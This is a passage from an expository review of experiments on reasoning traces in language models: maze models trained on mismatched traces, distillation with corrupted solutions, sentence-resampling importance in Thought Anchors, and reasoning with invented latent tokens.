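Models trained on exchanged traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the accuracy of the Wilson model trained on exchanged traces to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct traces. GRPO also raised the accuracy of the Searchformer model trained on correct traces to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of valid traces among its correct solutions fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Wen and colleagues' analysis implies that GRPO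 makes valid traces more likely only if they lead to correct solutions more often than invalid ones do, which may not have been the case here.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces improve accuracy, but not because of the meaning a reader would find in them. They claim only that intermediate text need not be meaningful, not that it never can be. The group argues more broadly in *Position* (2025) that researchers should stop treating such text as a record of thinking.

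Exchanged traces could have helped in at least two ways. They gave the model thousands of extra positions for hidden computation, as a very long row of dots would. Learning to predict the traces may also have taught the model how coordinates and neighboring cells relate, which it could then use to write the path. Training another model with equally long rows of dots would help distinguish between these explanations.

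Models trained on exchanged traces may do better than those trained on correct traces simply because they make fewer format errors. Across all the test mazes, the Wilson model trained on correct traces broke the trace format in 36% of its responses, compared with 10% for the one trained on exchanged traces. For the Searchformer models, the figures were 31% and 4%. A model that has learned to write correct traces must search each unfamiliar maze and may make mistakes, while one that has learned to write unrelated traces can produce a familiar trace for any maze.

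Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a valid path after an invalid trace. On the hardest Wilson mazes in one test, only 51.8% of the correct solutions had a valid trace. But a single wrong line makes a trace invalid, even though the trace can still contain most of the information the model needs. At about five tokens per line, a trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 lines. If each line were right 99.9% of the time, only 45% of such traces would be valid.

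The results also changed when the group used a pretrained model. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in ordinary English. On DFS mazes, it found 78.2% of the paths after learning from paths alone, 76.6% with exchanged traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On Drunkard's walk mazes, the figures were 61.5%, 38.1% and 53.4%. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because exchanged traces still produced a large improvement over the model before this training. But learning from paths alone produced at least as large an improvement on four of the five kinds of maze, so the exchanged traces added little or did harm. The model did better with correct traces than with exchanged ones on every kind of maze, so the content of the traces mattered for this pretrained model.

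### Wrong numbers and wrong order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which properties of a written solution matter in distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with altered versions of those solutions. When they changed the order or selection of steps, they did so only in the long reasoning, not in the worked solution after it. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, in percent.

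| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Original solutions | 66.3 |
| Other solutions, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

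Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns from the structure of the reasoning, and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The collapse to 2.7% shows that this conclusion is too strong. The model can tolerate a lot of noise in the content, but it still needs some correct content to learn from. With 70% of the digits replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% stay unchanged and another 7% are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the right one is still the best prediction. With all digits replaced, every digit is equally likely, and the model learns to write random numbers.

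Wrong final answers are also a mild corruption, since a long solution with a wrong answer may contain many correct steps. Removing the reflective phrases lowered the score by only 3.3 points, which suggests that the model can learn to reason at length from examples with little explicit doubt. The altered solutions probably still contained the alternatives and checks that those phrases had introduced.

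The structure that Li and colleagues describe also depends on meaning. A step taken from another problem may be sensible, but it doesn't help solve the current one. A shuffled step may refer to a result that hasn't been derived yet. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

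Replacing every step with one from another problem is similar to exchanging maze traces, but it had the opposite effect. After this training, Li and colleagues' model scored almost 10 points lower than it had with no training. One reason is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve many problems by writing relevant steps, and the training taught it to write irrelevant ones first. The small maze models had no such ability to lose. The maze traces were also complete and consistent, although they belonged to the wrong maze, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many solutions.

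Consistency seems to have mattered in the mazes too. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues found that as they exchanged a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as they approached a full exchange. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to work out the path without relying on them, but a mix of relevant and irrelevant traces gives it no consistent signal about which kind to write.

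### Changing one sentence at a time

These experiments changed the text that models learned from, so they do not show what a trained model uses while it solves a problem. Training on exchanged traces should not teach a model to rely on their content, but a model trained on correct traces may depend on every line. To test this, researchers have to change the text while the model is solving a problem, as Kim and colleagues did when they inserted expressions of doubt.

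Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for single sentences in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. These 20 solutions had an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model continued 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, the researchers kept the runs in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. They then compared the final answers:

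importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of runs ending in answer a when a different sentence takes the original's place, and q(a) is the share when the original stays. Suppose that, with the original sentence, 80% of runs end in 19 and 20% in 20. With a different sentence, 30% end in 19 and 70% in 20. With logarithms to base 2, the importance is 0.84 bits. If the shares were the same in both cases, it would be zero.

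Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, were more important on average than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first headed for 20, because each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary ones. Its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. (The first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three places.)

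Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations ranked as the most important sentences under this method. It missed the importance of the 13th sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence proposed.

The two methods measure different things. Once the model has settled on a plan, it can usually carry out the same calculation even if one sentence changes, so resampling that sentence has little effect on the final answer. The model may still need the result of the calculation, which is why a forced answer changes once the result has been written. A low resampling score therefore means that the model can replace a step, not that the step is unnecessary. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle cases where several routes lead to the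 same sentence or answer.

The main results come from only 20 solutions, but they show that changing a sentence's meaning can change the final answer. They support the idea that written reasoning guides a search within a single attempt, since the most influential sentences tended to be those where the model chose or abandoned an approach. They also fit the view that writing helps the model represent the problem better, because a new approach produces intermediate results that later steps can use.

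### Useful text need not describe the computation

A written step can carry information that the model needs without explaining how the model works. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, from reasoning text, which is the meaning a reader takes from those tokens. In the cup problem, a model could use a different arbitrary symbol for each possible order of the cups. A reader without the key couldn't understand the symbols, but the model would lose track of the cups if it wrote the wrong one.

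*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) trained models to reason in a similar way, using invented tokens that had no meaning at first. In the first stage, the model saw a problem, a chain of thought in words, a short sequence of invented tokens, and the answer. It could use the worded chain when processing the invented tokens, but only the problem and the invented tokens when predicting the answer. Anything useful in the worded chain could therefore reach the answer only through the hidden states at the invented tokens. The model then learned to write these tokens from the problem alone, and later improved its use of them through reinforcement learning.

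The resulting models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than models that reasoned in words, and performed about as well on competition mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several facts. A model can therefore solve these problems without readable steps, although the training relied on such steps at the start.

Accuracy alone does not show how much of this benefit comes from the choice of invented tokens and how much from the extra positions, which even identical dots provide. The models came to use a few tokens very often and most rarely, much as people use words, so their choices were not simply random. Swapping the invented sequences between problems while the model solved them would show how much information about each problem the tokens carry.
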